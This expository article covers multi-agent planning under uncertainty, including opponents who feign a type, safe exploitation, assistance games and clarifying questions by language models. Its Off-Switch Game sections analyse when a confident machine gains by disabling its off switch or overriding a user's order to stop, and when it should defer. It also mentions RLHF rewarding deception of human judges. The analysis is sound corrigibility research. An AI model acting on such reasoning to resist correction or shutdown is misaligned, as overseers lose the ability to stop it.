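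A full search is difficult because, by Zhu and Lin's count, it considers every combination of the planner's action and the other agents' goals and actions. With two agents on the smallest map, that is 5 × 30 × 5 = 750 combinations per step. With four agents and 85 possible goals each, it is about 384 million.

For larger groups, the planners therefore sample possible futures. Several get their final estimate from a program that quickly finds collision-free routes for all agents at once. The planner draws a goal for each agent from its belief and runs the program, then repeats this several times and averages the length of its own route. If the routes are the shortest possible, they form a Nash equilibrium, which means that no agent could do better by changing only its own route. But this helps only if the other agents follow their assigned routes, which they haven't been told.

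### Five steps, six steps or seven

The full belief planner is not among the thirteen because it is too slow. Zhu and Lin ran it only on a three-by-three grid with one other agent. It reached its goal in 5 steps, while QMDP needed 6 and the noise model needed 7. Revising the belief and replanning after every move did not help the noise model here. The trip was so short that the planner had to account in advance for what it would learn.

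This is one layout, chosen as an illustration, and the exact plan took about two hours to compute. QMDP took 0.4 seconds.

In another of Zhu and Lin's examples, the planner's agent moves one cell down, which is the only move on a shortest path to its goal. The other agent moves at the same time, showing that its own goal must lie in the lower part of the map. The planner's agent then turns left. Zhu and Lin call the move down a probing action because it brings information without reducing future reward, whereas edging forward at the junction lost the agent a point.

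The name is a slight overstatement. The other agent takes a shortest path and ignores everyone, so it would have made the same move whatever the planner did. The better planners gained a route that let them use the information from that move, which other planners also saw but could not use.

### From two agents to fifty

In the main experiment, the score is the average number of steps to the goal, so lower is better. A collision counts as the maximum number of steps allowed, which is 144 on the 20-agent map and 256 on the 50-agent map.

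Some of the planners do very little planning. The simplest follows the shortest path and ignores the other agents. A more cautious one excludes any move that could lead to a collision, given all the moves the other agents could make next, and takes the remaining move that leaves the shortest distance to the goal. It can wait forever if another agent stops on its only shortest path. An improved version treats a nearby agent that has stood still for long enough as an obstacle and goes round it.

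The table shows results against goal-directed agents. Some of these agents ignore all others, some occasionally move at random and some follow the cautious rule. A dash means the planner was too slow to run.

| Planner | 2 agents, smallest map | 4 agents | 20 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, ignoring everyone | 7.25 | 13.40 | 88.5 | 182.0 |
| Noise model, never updated | 6.62 | – | – | – |
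| Noise model, updated and replanned | 4.76 | – | – | – |
| Full tree search | 4.74 | 8.26 | – | – |
| Sampled tree search (better version) | 5.47 | 11.71 | 56.0 | 119.3 |
| Cautious rule | 7.33 | 13.53 | 73.9 | 111.8 |
| Cautious rule that goes round stationary agents | 4.95 | 8.44 | 35.5 | 74.6 |

On the smallest map, the shortest path averages 4.16 steps with no other agents in the way, and no planner could do better. Updating the belief cut the noise model's average from 6.62 steps to 4.76, about three-quarters of the possible improvement. Even perfect knowledge of every agent's goal could have saved at most another 0.6 steps on average, so planning actions to learn those goals could add very little to passive learning.

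Much of this gain probably came from recognizing when other agents had stopped for good. A planner with a frozen belief continues to treat an agent that has reached its goal as if it might move at any moment, and Zhu and Lin show a case in which the planner waits behind such an agent indefinitely. A planner that updates its belief soon infers that the agent is staying where it is. The cautious rule has the same weakness as the frozen belief, and on the smallest map it did no better than ignoring all other agents. Adding the assumption that long-stationary agents will not move lowered its score from 7.33 to 4.95.

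The full tree search revised its belief over two simulated steps and scored 4.74, nearly the same as the passive learner. The two planners also used different final estimates, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of how they learn. The tree search took an average of 77 seconds to compute, compared with 3.4 seconds for the noise model and less than a millisecond for the cautious rule. The gaps between 4.74, 4.76 and 4.95 are small enough to be chance in 500 runs.

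A neural network trained to act on the belief did worse, scoring 5.74 with updating and 5.92 without, though in principle this method should learn to plan over future beliefs. The plans based on equilibrium routes were not the best in any test.

With 20 agents, the improved cautious rule scored 35.5 and the better tree search 56.0, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The rule needed about 5 milliseconds and the search about 32 seconds. In that time the search ran only 80 simulations, in a problem with about 10¹⁴ combinations of actions at each step. Much faster software, like the parallel planner that Jin and colleagues built for cars, might narrow the gap.

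The scoring also rewards caution. On the 20-agent map, the shortest path averages 11 steps and a collision counts as 144, so a planner could wait 100 steps and still score better than one that collided. The cautious rule would do less well in a task where delay mattered more.

Zhu and Lin also let every agent use the same planner. With 50 agents, the plain cautious rule then scored 76.7, while the version that goes round stationary agents scored 209.2, not far from the maximum of 256. This is probably because that version's assumption that stationary agents will stay put was no longer true. In a crowd of cautious agents, many stand still only because they are waiting, and they may set off again just as a neighbour goes round them.

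### Agents that chase the planner

In another test, the other agents sometimes headed for the planner's agent instead of their own goals. The planner's list of agent types didn't include this behavior, so its model was misspecified.

| Planner | 2 agents, smallest map | 4 agents | 20 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium routes, never updated | 12.30 | 20.06 | 91.9 | 182.2 |
| Equilibrium routes, updated | 11.81 | 19.71 | 90.8 | 188.2 |
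| Sampled tree search (better version) | 6.93 | 18.54 | 64.0 | 132.9 |
| Cautious rule | 5.18 | 11.43 | 40.3 | 79.4 |
| Cautious rule that goes round stationary agents | 5.18 | 11.76 | 40.6 | 79.8 |

Updating beliefs about the other agents' goals improved the equilibrium planner's score by about 15 steps against goal-directed agents on the 20-agent map, but by only 1 step against chasers. At any moment, a chaser moves like an agent whose goal is the cell where the planner's agent is standing. The planner's belief about the chaser's goal therefore shifts towards that cell, and the planner expects the chaser to stop there, but the chaser keeps following when the planner's agent moves on.

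Zhu and Lin write that it is sometimes better not to update the belief against such opponents. In these scores, updating made the result worse only with 50 agents, by 6 steps, and individual runs varied so much that chance could easily explain the difference. On the smallest map, the noise model scored 5.00 without updating and 4.96 with it. The scores are therefore much stronger evidence that updating stops helping than that it does harm.

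The cautious rule needs no list of types. Zhu and Lin compare it to a search that assumes the worst of every opponent. It is therefore a form of worst-case planning, but it looks only one step ahead, so it is less conservative than planners that guard against every possible misfortune at once.

### When beliefs settle on the truth

Bayes' rule can only shift probability among the types on the planner's list, so any guarantee that the belief will become accurate has to assume something about the list. The best-known guarantee is in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993). The setting is an infinitely repeated game in which each player knows its own payoffs and plays a best response to its beliefs about the other's policy. If each player gives positive probability to the policy the other is really following, an assumption called a "grain of truth", both come to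 predict the course of the game accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

The planner can learn another agent's true type even if it initially gives that type a very small probability. If the initial odds against the true type are a million to one, and each observation is twice as likely under that type as under the alternatives, the planner will consider the true type more likely than not after twenty observations.

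However, the theorem guarantees accurate predictions only of what actually happens. An agent that always cooperates, for example, predicts a grim-trigger player's every move correctly but never finds out how that player punishes defection. Accurate forecasts so far therefore don't show that a planner can predict how another agent would respond to an action the planner has not tried.

The condition is also harder to meet than it sounds. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a forum post, calls it very strict and notes that learning fails without it. One difficulty is that the other player may be learning too. Its policy then depends on its beliefs about the planner, so the planner's list has to include learners that model the planner. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) cites results showing that in some games, players cannot both predict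 correctly and play optimally given their predictions.

Albrecht and colleagues study a single planner that uses a guessed list of types and tries to complete a task. They show that the convergence result also holds here, and they consider types that are redrawn at every step. Two of the researchers had assumed redrawn types in an earlier experiment with human players, because people might switch between several simple ways of playing.

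Most planners of this kind multiply together the probabilities of all the actions they have seen, and this can go badly wrong if the type keeps changing. Suppose that Carla's car belongs to two people. A courteous driver, who gives way 90% of the time, takes it on 60% of days, and a pushy driver, who gives way 15% of the time, takes it on the rest. The car gives way on 60% of days. The planner thinks that one person drives it every day. After 20 meetings the car has given way 12 times, and the planner calculates

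odds that the driver is courteous = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.9 / 0.15)¹² × (0.1 / 0.85)⁸ ≈ 120

The planner now assigns a probability of more than 99% to the driver being courteous, and it forecasts an 89% chance that the car will give way tomorrow. Its forecast before any observations was 60%, which was right. More data only raises the probability it assigns to the wrong answer. A noise model would have kept the forecast at 60% throughout.

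One remedy is to add a type that gives way 60% of the time, which would soon receive most of the probability. Albrecht and colleagues also analyse other ways of updating the belief, which can identify types that are redrawn at random or correlated between agents.

Another option is to check whether even the most probable type fits the observed behaviour. A driver who gives way 90% of the time would have only a 0.04% chance of doing so on 12 or fewer of 20 days. Comparing the listed types only with one another doesn't reveal this poor fit, because the alternative fits even worse. Albrecht and colleagues developed an automatic test that runs this kind of check during the interaction. The test can show that a type is wrong, but the planner still has to decide how to respond. Falling back on a cautious rule seems sensible.

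Albrecht and colleagues identify conditions under which a planner with inaccurate types can still complete its task, even optimally. On the grid, for example, mistaking an agent's goal for the cell next to it is harmless if both goals imply the same moves until the two agents have passed each other.

Convergence is harder still when the opponent has private information, such as the cards in its hand. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that existing methods for modelling such opponents can fail to converge on the truth, and proposes one that does converge under stated assumptions.

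### Opponents that feign a type

The chasers misled the planner without trying to. An opponent that knows the planner is learning can mislead it on purpose.

Suppose that giving way at the narrow bridge delays another driver by 1 minute, while a stand-off delays him by 3. He would normally give way every day and lose 100 minutes in 100 days. But if he refuses on the first day, a planner that expects fixed habits will conclude that he never gives way and will let him go first from then on, so he loses only 3 minutes. Fooling a planner that learned more slowly would delay him more.

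In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study how much an opponent can gain in this way. They give the example of a pool shark, who plays badly until somebody agrees to play for money. Their learners respond only to how often the opponent has made each move. One common learner chooses whatever would have scored best against all the opponent's past moves, which is the right policy if the opponent draws each move at random from a fixed distribution.

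This can fail badly in a guessing game. An opponent hides a coin in one hand, and the planner wins 1 point if it guesses the hand and loses 1 if it doesn't. The planner guesses the hand that has held the coin more often, or left if the two are equal. The opponent alternates hands, starting with the right. Before each odd round the counts are equal, so the planner guesses left, but the coin is in the right hand. Before each even round the right hand is one ahead, so the planner guesses right, but the coin is in the left. The planner loses every round, even though the counts look like those from a fair coin toss.

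The planner mistakenly treats the other player like Anna, as a source of random moves with an unknown rate. Ahmadi and colleagues analyse a version in which the learner may also sit out a round for a tiny reward. The opponent still wins about half the rounds, although it could expect to gain nothing if it announced a fixed mixture of moves in advance. They call this difference the deception bonus.

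The bonus is zero in some games, for example when one of the learner's actions is best whatever the opponent does. The best deception against this learner can also be very hard to find. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even approximating it is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But an opponent may not need the best deception, since a simple pattern is enough in the coin game.

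### Risking only what the opponent has given away

If the planner guesses at random in the coin game, it breaks even on average against any opponent. No other strategy guarantees more, so the value of the game is 0. But it also only breaks even against an opponent who hides the coin in the left hand 80% of the time, although always guessing left would win an average of 0.6 points a round.

McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, pointed out that many methods for modelling opponents could do arbitrarily badly against an opponent they cannot model. They proposed limiting how far the planner's expected payoff may fall below a safe value, and adjusting that limit during play. Their proof of safety holds only for an infinitely long game, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

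Ganzfried and Sandholm at first conjectured that no method could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, then disproved their own conjecture. Their idea is to risk only what the opponent has already given away. A gift is a move that does worse than the opponent's best reply to an equilibrium policy. The planner keeps an account of gifts:

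new account = old account + expected payoff against the opponent's move − value of the game

In one of their algorithms, the planner plays an equilibrium policy until the account covers the most the planner could expect to lose in a round by exploiting its model of the opponent. It then exploits the model for as long as the account covers that loss.

The original coin game has no gifts, because every way of hiding the coin breaks even against random guesses. Suppose the opponent can also drop the coin, which gives the planner a point whatever it guesses. The planner guesses at random for ten rounds, and then the opponent drops the coin once. The account is then 1, just enough to risk guessing left with certainty.

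One opponent hides the coin in the left hand 80% of the time out of habit, and hid it there in eight of the first ten rounds. Another used the left hand in all ten rounds to set a trap, and now switches to the right. The table gives the planner's expected points, including the point for the dropped coin.

| Planner | Habit, next 100 rounds | Trap, next 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 1 | 1 |
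| Guesses the more frequent hand | 61 | −9 |
| Risks only its account | 46 | 0 |

Against the trap, the safe planner loses the only point in its account and returns to random guesses. Against the habit, each correct guess adds a point to the account, so the planner can usually keep going. But early bad luck has a 25% chance of emptying the account, and the planner then has to wait for another dropped coin, so its expected score is 46 points rather than 61.

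The account has to leave out winnings that come from luck. If the planner wins its first random guess, the opponent has given nothing away, because the guess had an average payoff of zero. A planner that staked these winnings against a clever opponent would finish with 0 if its first guess was right and −1 if it was wrong, for an average of −0.5.

A safe planner must therefore pass up some gains. An opponent that always hides the coin in the left hand, but never drops it, makes no gift, so the planner is not allowed to exploit the pattern even when it is practically certain of it.

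In poker, the planner also has to judge how generous an opponent's move was without being sure what the opponent would have done with other cards. Under Jeary and Turrini's rule, the planner assumes the least generous policy consistent with what it saw. They also extend the method to games too large for anyone to compute an exact equilibrium. In these games, the planner starts from an approximate equilibrium and guarantees only that policy's worst-case result.

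A planner may accept a small risk in return for a larger gain. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) set a limit on the expected loss per hand. Their program looks for actions that an opponent clearly takes more or less often than an equilibrium player would, and computes a response that allows for the opponent acting differently. Before playing this response, it calculates the most that any opponent could win against it. If that exceeds the limit, it tries a more cautious response.

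A wrong model can therefore reduce what the program wins, but it can't raise the worst expected loss above the limit. In Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker, the program won 6.2 times as much as a method that waited for conclusive evidence before exploiting an opponent. Another method used the same evidence but mixed an equilibrium policy with one that fully exploited the opponent's apparent weakness, and its worst-case loss was 13.6 times the limit.

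How good this trade-off is depends on the game. Against one opponent in Leduc, a half-strength response achieved 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exposure to loss. In the coin game, a partial response has no similar advantage, because guessing left more often raises the possible gain and the possible loss in fixed proportion. The method also needs a game small enough to compute the worst case exactly. The limit applies to each hand separately, so a deceiver can take that much every hand, whereas the gift account protects the total across hands.

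These methods protect the planner from getting less than it could have guaranteed itself, but the feigning driver at the bridge exploits it without pushing it below that level. A planner that always lets him go first still gets its guaranteed payoff, and he keeps it from getting more. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) addresses games in which both players can gain. Its algorithm learns which of several classes of opponent it faces, but switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome if it finds evidence of exploitation.

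At the bridge, the planner could similarly refuse to give way on some days, even to a driver who seems never to give way himself. Each stand-off delays the driver by 3 minutes, while giving way would delay him by 1, so he has no reason to pretend that he never gives way if the planner refuses on more than a third of days. The planner also loses time in these stand-offs, and it gains nothing in return if the driver really never gives way.

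## Assistants that are unsure what their users want

A driver or card player may want to hide their type, but a user normally wants an assistant to know their wishes, and the assistant can ask. Engineers describe those wishes with a reward function, which gives each state a number for how much the user values it. This function is the user's type, and the assistant starts with a belief about it.

An assistant can be very unsure about the reward and still see no point in asking if its model of the future excludes the possibility of learning more.

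### When uncertainty about rewards averages out

A theorem in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) covers this case. Suppose a planner knows the transition probabilities of an MDP and has a belief about the reward function, but will receive no further evidence about it. Its best policy is then the best policy for the average reward function under that belief.

The proof is short. A policy determines how often the planner can expect to visit each state, and these expected visits do not depend on the reward:

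value of a policy = sum over states s of [expected discounted visits to s × reward of s]

The calculation only multiplies each reward by a fixed number and adds the results, so averaging the values gives the same answer as averaging the rewards first. This isn't true of unknown odds, as in the case of the queue that might not clear.

A planner that cannot learn more about a user's fixed, unknown wish can therefore treat it as if it were redrawn every time. In an invented example, an assistant can do a job for a user on five evenings. The job is worth 10 points if the user likes it, which has a 60% chance, and −12 if they don't. That averages 1.2 points per evening, so doing the job on all five evenings is worth 6 points on average, whether the user has one fixed taste or a new one every evening.

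If the assistant can see the user's reaction on the first evening and stop, its expected score depends on whether the user's taste is fixed or changes at random. With a fixed taste, the assistant expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 12 = 25.2 points. With a taste that changes at random, it still expects 6, because the first reaction doesn't help it predict the second.

### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a person who can switch a machine off breaks the theorem's assumption, because pressing the switch is evidence about what the person wants. In the game, a machine considers one action for a user. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the user to either allow it or switch the machine off.

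Let the action again be worth 10 points with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4, and let switching off be worth 0.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a user who knows what they want | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Wait, with a noise model of the user | 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 |

A machine that waits for a well-informed user to decide scores 4.8 points more than one that acts at once. The user's decision helps the machine in the same way that perfect information about the other driver helps at the junction, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare this benefit to the value of information.

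In the last row, the machine also predicts correctly that the user will press the switch 40% of the time. But it treats the press as a random event that is no more likely when the action is bad, so waiting only adds a chance of losing an action worth 1.2 on average. A machine with this model never gains by leaving the switch working, however uncertain it is about what the user wants.

The gain from waiting splits neatly into these two parts:

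gain from waiting = (how closely permission tracks the action's worth) − (what random interruptions would lose)

The first part is the covariance between the user's permission and the action's value, here 6 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 5.28. The second is 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, and subtracting it from the first gives 4.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a version for a machine whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve. In that version, the first part grows with the variance of the belief, so a less certain machine has more reason to wait.

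### Users who make mistakes

Suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 12 = 6 − 10.8e

Waiting is better than acting at once only while e is below 0.44. People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent with a noisily rational model. The user allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. At β = 10, the user wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 23% of the time, and waiting is worth about 3.3 points. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and proves that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

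How many mistakes the machine should tolerate depends on how sure it already is:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a user who never errs | Waiting is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6.0 | 44% |
| 80% | 5.6 | 8.0 | 23% |
| 95% | 8.9 | 9.5 | 6% |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows that it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the toddler should not have an off switch.

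These figures also assume that waiting has no downside. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results depend on this assumption. If each interruption takes half a point from the user, a machine that is 95% sure should still wait for a user who never makes mistakes, but one that is 99% sure should not.

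A designer might try to keep a machine deferential by making it less certain about what the user wants than the evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the machine's incentive to wait. It also reduced the machine's value to the user, especially when there were many possible actions, because a machine with no information about what the user wants has no basis for choosing which action to propose.

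### When the machine has learned enough

The last rows of the table illustrate the best-known objection to this approach. As a machine learns what a user wants, its reason to defer shrinks towards zero. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the objection, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the Off-Switch Game.

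Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the machine can learn about the user's wishes only from the switch. If it had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

One reply is that a machine that has correctly learned what the user wants does no harm by acting on it. If it is right 99% of the time when it is 99% sure, and the user errs more than 1.2% of the time, the user is better off on average when it acts without asking. Critics answer that people want an off switch mainly for cases where the machine has learned the wrong thing. The incentive to defer comes from the machine's belief, so it disappears whenever the machine becomes certain, even if it is wrong.

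The critics seem right that uncertainty about rewards cannot replace a sound way of learning them. But this uncertainty still gives a machine a reason to accept correction while it has much to learn. A machine with a fixed objective has no such reason unless it expects the user never to make mistakes.

### A wrong model of the user

The dispute is therefore largely about misspecification. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the problem with a caricature, in which a machine intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine is unsure which colour that is, so it has a reason to ask about colours, but not about whether anyone wants the paperclips, because every reward function it considers assigns value to them.

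A less extreme machine can also dismiss a correction. Suppose it is 99% sure that an action is good and believes that the user errs 5% of the time. When the user tells it to stop, Bayes' rule gives

P(good | told to stop) = 0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.84

The action still looks worth about 6.5 points, so a machine that could override the user would do so. It treats the order as a slip, as a player in the noisy Prisoner's Dilemma excuses a defection by a trusted partner. If it treats each order as independent evidence, a second order to stop lowers the probability to 22%, and it gives up. But if it attributes the first order to a lasting misunderstanding, the second barely changes the probability. If it started out completely certain, no number of orders would change its mind.

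Users may also be unsure what they like. Someone may order an unfamiliar dish to find out how it tastes, but an assistant that assumes its user already knows will count the order as evidence of a preference. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies users who are still learning which of several options has the best average reward. The paper simulates 100,000 runs and measures regret, the reward a user loses by not always choosing the best option. An assistant with the correct model of how the user learns reduced regret for most kinds of learner. One that assumed the user was already choosing almost optimally sometimes left them worse off than with no assistant.

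### When both sides have private information

A user who knows no more than the machine adds nothing by deciding. If both put the chance that the action is good at 60%, the user always lets the machine proceed, so waiting is worth the same 1.2 points as acting. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the pair loses nothing when the machine never waits, provided it has all the relevant information the user has. They also prove that if the user has all the relevant information the machine has, the pair loses nothing when the machine always waits.

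Most users and assistants fall in between, since each knows something that the other doesn't. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

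| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1 point, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages 2. The pair then averages 1 point. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields 1 point on average and modern code 2.5, for an overall average of 1.75.

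So the assistant sometimes acts without asking the user, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its interests. Because the assistant doesn't ask about legacy code, a user who knows its policy can also infer from being asked that the code is modern.

A simpler solution is to let the assistant tell the user which code it has. The user can then choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2 points, and the assistant can always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed. Partial communication is less reliable, and they construct games in which allowing the assistant one additional message changes its best policy from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

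Giving the user more information can have the same effect. In a second version of the example, there are three equally likely operating systems and two types of code:

| User's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait, and the pair expects 1 point. If the user sees the whole number, the pair expects 1.17 points if the assistant always waits, but 1.33 if it runs code A without asking. The better-informed user can decide well about code B, and does so best when they don't also have to allow for code A.

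More information never lowers the pair's best possible payoff in these games, although it may make the assistant wait more or less often. That guarantee assumes the user takes account of the assistant's policy. Garber and colleagues show that telling the user more can make the result worse when the user ignores what the assistant's question implies. Their model covers a single decision, so it doesn't apply to cases where an assistant can build a shared understanding with its user over time.

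### Learning what the user wants during the task

An assistance game extends this idea from one decision to a whole task. The user and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the user knows the reward function. The assistant plans with its belief about that function as part of the state, as the full belief planner did at the junction. In reward learning, a common alternative, one program first estimates what the user wants, and a separate program then acts on that estimate.

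Shah, Freire and colleagues compare these approaches in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. In their example, which Rohin Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and out of reach. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, ask her which filling she wants when she gets home, and then finish the pie.

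To use invented numbers, suppose Alice's favourite pie is worth 9 points and each of the other two is worth 3. Making the crust takes an hour, filling and baking the pie takes another, and each hour Alice waits after coming home subtracts 2 points.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess the filling and have the pie ready | 9 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 5 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then make the whole pie | 9 − 4 = 5 |
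| Make the crust, ask Alice, then finish the pie | 9 − 2 = 7 |

Reward learning allows only the first two plans, because the robot has to finish asking before it starts to bake. The third plan resembles contingency planning for cars. According to Shah, an assistance game reduces to reward learning if all communication has to happen before any action, so the benefit comes from mixing communication with action.

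Planning the questions together with the work also helps the robot choose which questions to ask. Shah imagines a household robot that sets out to learn its owner's whole reward function. It asks when the owner likes to have dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would hide if Martians landed. Each answer would reduce its uncertainty about the reward, but a robot that considers what it is likely to do next can leave the last question until there are signs of Martians.

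The assistant can also learn without asking. If it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away. A system that learns the reward first would need to watch a complete demonstration and could help only the next time.

Shah stresses that the paper describes what an ideal assistant would do, not how to build one. Working out what it would do is as hard as solving other POMDPs, and until recently researchers had studied assistance games only in simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for larger ones. It proposes assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. That training can reward a model for deceiving the people who judge it.

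In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study an assistant that repeatedly faces the same kind of problem and sees only the user's actions. They give the first algorithms proven to learn efficiently in this setting. They measure performance by how far the assistant and user fall short of the best joint policies they could have chosen in hindsight.

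### Why a language model's answers vary

People now mostly meet this problem when they type a request to a language model. A common way to estimate the model's uncertainty is to give it the same request many times and see how much its answers differ. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the result mixes several things which call for different responses. Suppose a model divides its answers equally between two possibilities for each of these requests:

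| Request | Why the answers differ | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| When did the first Harry Potter film come out? | The date depends on the country | Ask which country, or give both dates |
| When did a certain small village open its first school? | The model doesn't know | Look it up, or admit to not knowing |
| Suggest a name for a grey cat | Both names are fine | Give either name |

In all three cases the entropy of the answers is 1 bit, so the assistant cannot use this measure to decide what to do. Kirchhof and colleagues add that some answers differ only in wording, as when two sentences give the same date.

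They write the effect of an unclear task as a mixture, here with a sum in place of their integral:

P(answer | request) = sum over possible tasks t of P(answer | t) × P(t | request)

This has the same form as the planner's forecast for Carla at the bridge. The average hides which part of the uncertainty a question to the user could remove. To find that part, the assistant can compare the present spread with the spread it expects after the user replies:

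spread removed by asking = H(answers) − average over possible replies of H(answers, given the reply)

Suppose the two countries are equally likely, and the model would choose the right date 90% of the time if it knew the country. Asking would then reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a drop of 0.53 bits. For the village school, the user presumably doesn't know the answer either, so asking wouldn't reduce the entropy.

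Kirchhof and colleagues suggest a measure of this kind for choosing follow-up questions. It has the same weakness as the rewards for information that some cars use. Asking whether the cat's owner prefers short names might remove the whole bit of uncertainty, but the answer is useless if the owner would be happy with either name.

Separate scores for aleatory and epistemic uncertainty would not solve the problem. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), who calculated both scores with many methods, including groups of image classifiers. The two scores rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. In a conversation, the right label for the doubt about the country also depends on whether the assistant can ask the user a question.

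An assistant can sometimes describe its uncertainty in the answer instead of asking the user a question. For example, it might give both release dates and the country for each. Kirchhof and colleagues think this is often more useful to a person than a single probability, provided the list reflects the model's actual uncertainty and isn't a stock list from its training data. They accept that a number is easier to use if another program will read the output.

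### Asking or guessing

Unclear requests are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Min and colleagues that found ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches. They also cite a 2024 test by Zhang and colleagues of how well language models detect ambiguous questions. The best model, a version of GPT-3.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human judges rated only 53% of the follow-up questions as helpful in resolving the ambiguity. Current models are far more capable than the early ones tested.

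A newer experiment, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), suggests that the problem has partly moved from noticing ambiguity to acting on it. It tested models on ambiguous, unambiguous and disambiguated questions. In one part, the models received each question either alone or with retrieved documents that might help answer it. In another, they had to judge whether the question was ambiguous and identify the kind of ambiguity.

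The models often recognised ambiguity when asked to judge it. When asked just to respond to the same kind of question, they rarely expressed doubt and usually committed to one reading. Retrieved documents made the models' answers more accurate for all three kinds of question, but also made the models less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. A likely reason is that a document that answers one reading makes that reading look like the only one.

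Training may encourage assistants to guess instead of asking. If a person or program scores each reply by itself, a clarifying question looks worse than a reasonable guess, because the score leaves out the better answer that the question makes possible one turn later. The noise model undervalued edging forward at the junction for a similar reason.

But a model that always asked would be tiresome. Kirchhof and colleagues describe three ways an assistant can mishandle an unclear request. It can ask so many questions that the user loses interest, ask none and give a long or vague answer that covers every possibility, or silently fill the gaps with its own assumptions.

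How much asking is too much depends on how much a clarifying question bothers the user. In an invented example, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 4. The assistant always answers clear questions correctly. When a question is ambiguous, it guesses the meaning correctly 60% of the time, so guessing earns 4.4 points on average. In this example, 56% of users' questions are ambiguous, as in Natural Questions, and the assistant detects ambiguity with 57% accuracy, like the best model in the 2024 test.

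| Rule | A question costs 1 point | A question costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Always ask | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Ask when the 57% detector finds ambiguity | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| Ask exactly when the question is ambiguous | 9.4 | 7.8 |

With such a weak detector, the assistant would do better to always ask when the penalty for a question is small and never ask when it is large. The detector helps only if the penalty is between about 2.7 and 3.5 points. A perfect detector is better than either fixed rule at both the small and the large penalty, so it is worth finding out whether models can use the ambiguity they already detect.

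The table's numbers also apply only if the user can answer. Kirchhof and colleagues note that people can usually explain what they are trying to do, but may not know a missing fact. With the same numbers, if asking carries a 1-point penalty, it is worthwhile to ask about an ambiguous question when the user has at least an 18% chance of knowing the answer. With a 4-point penalty, the chance must be at least 71%.

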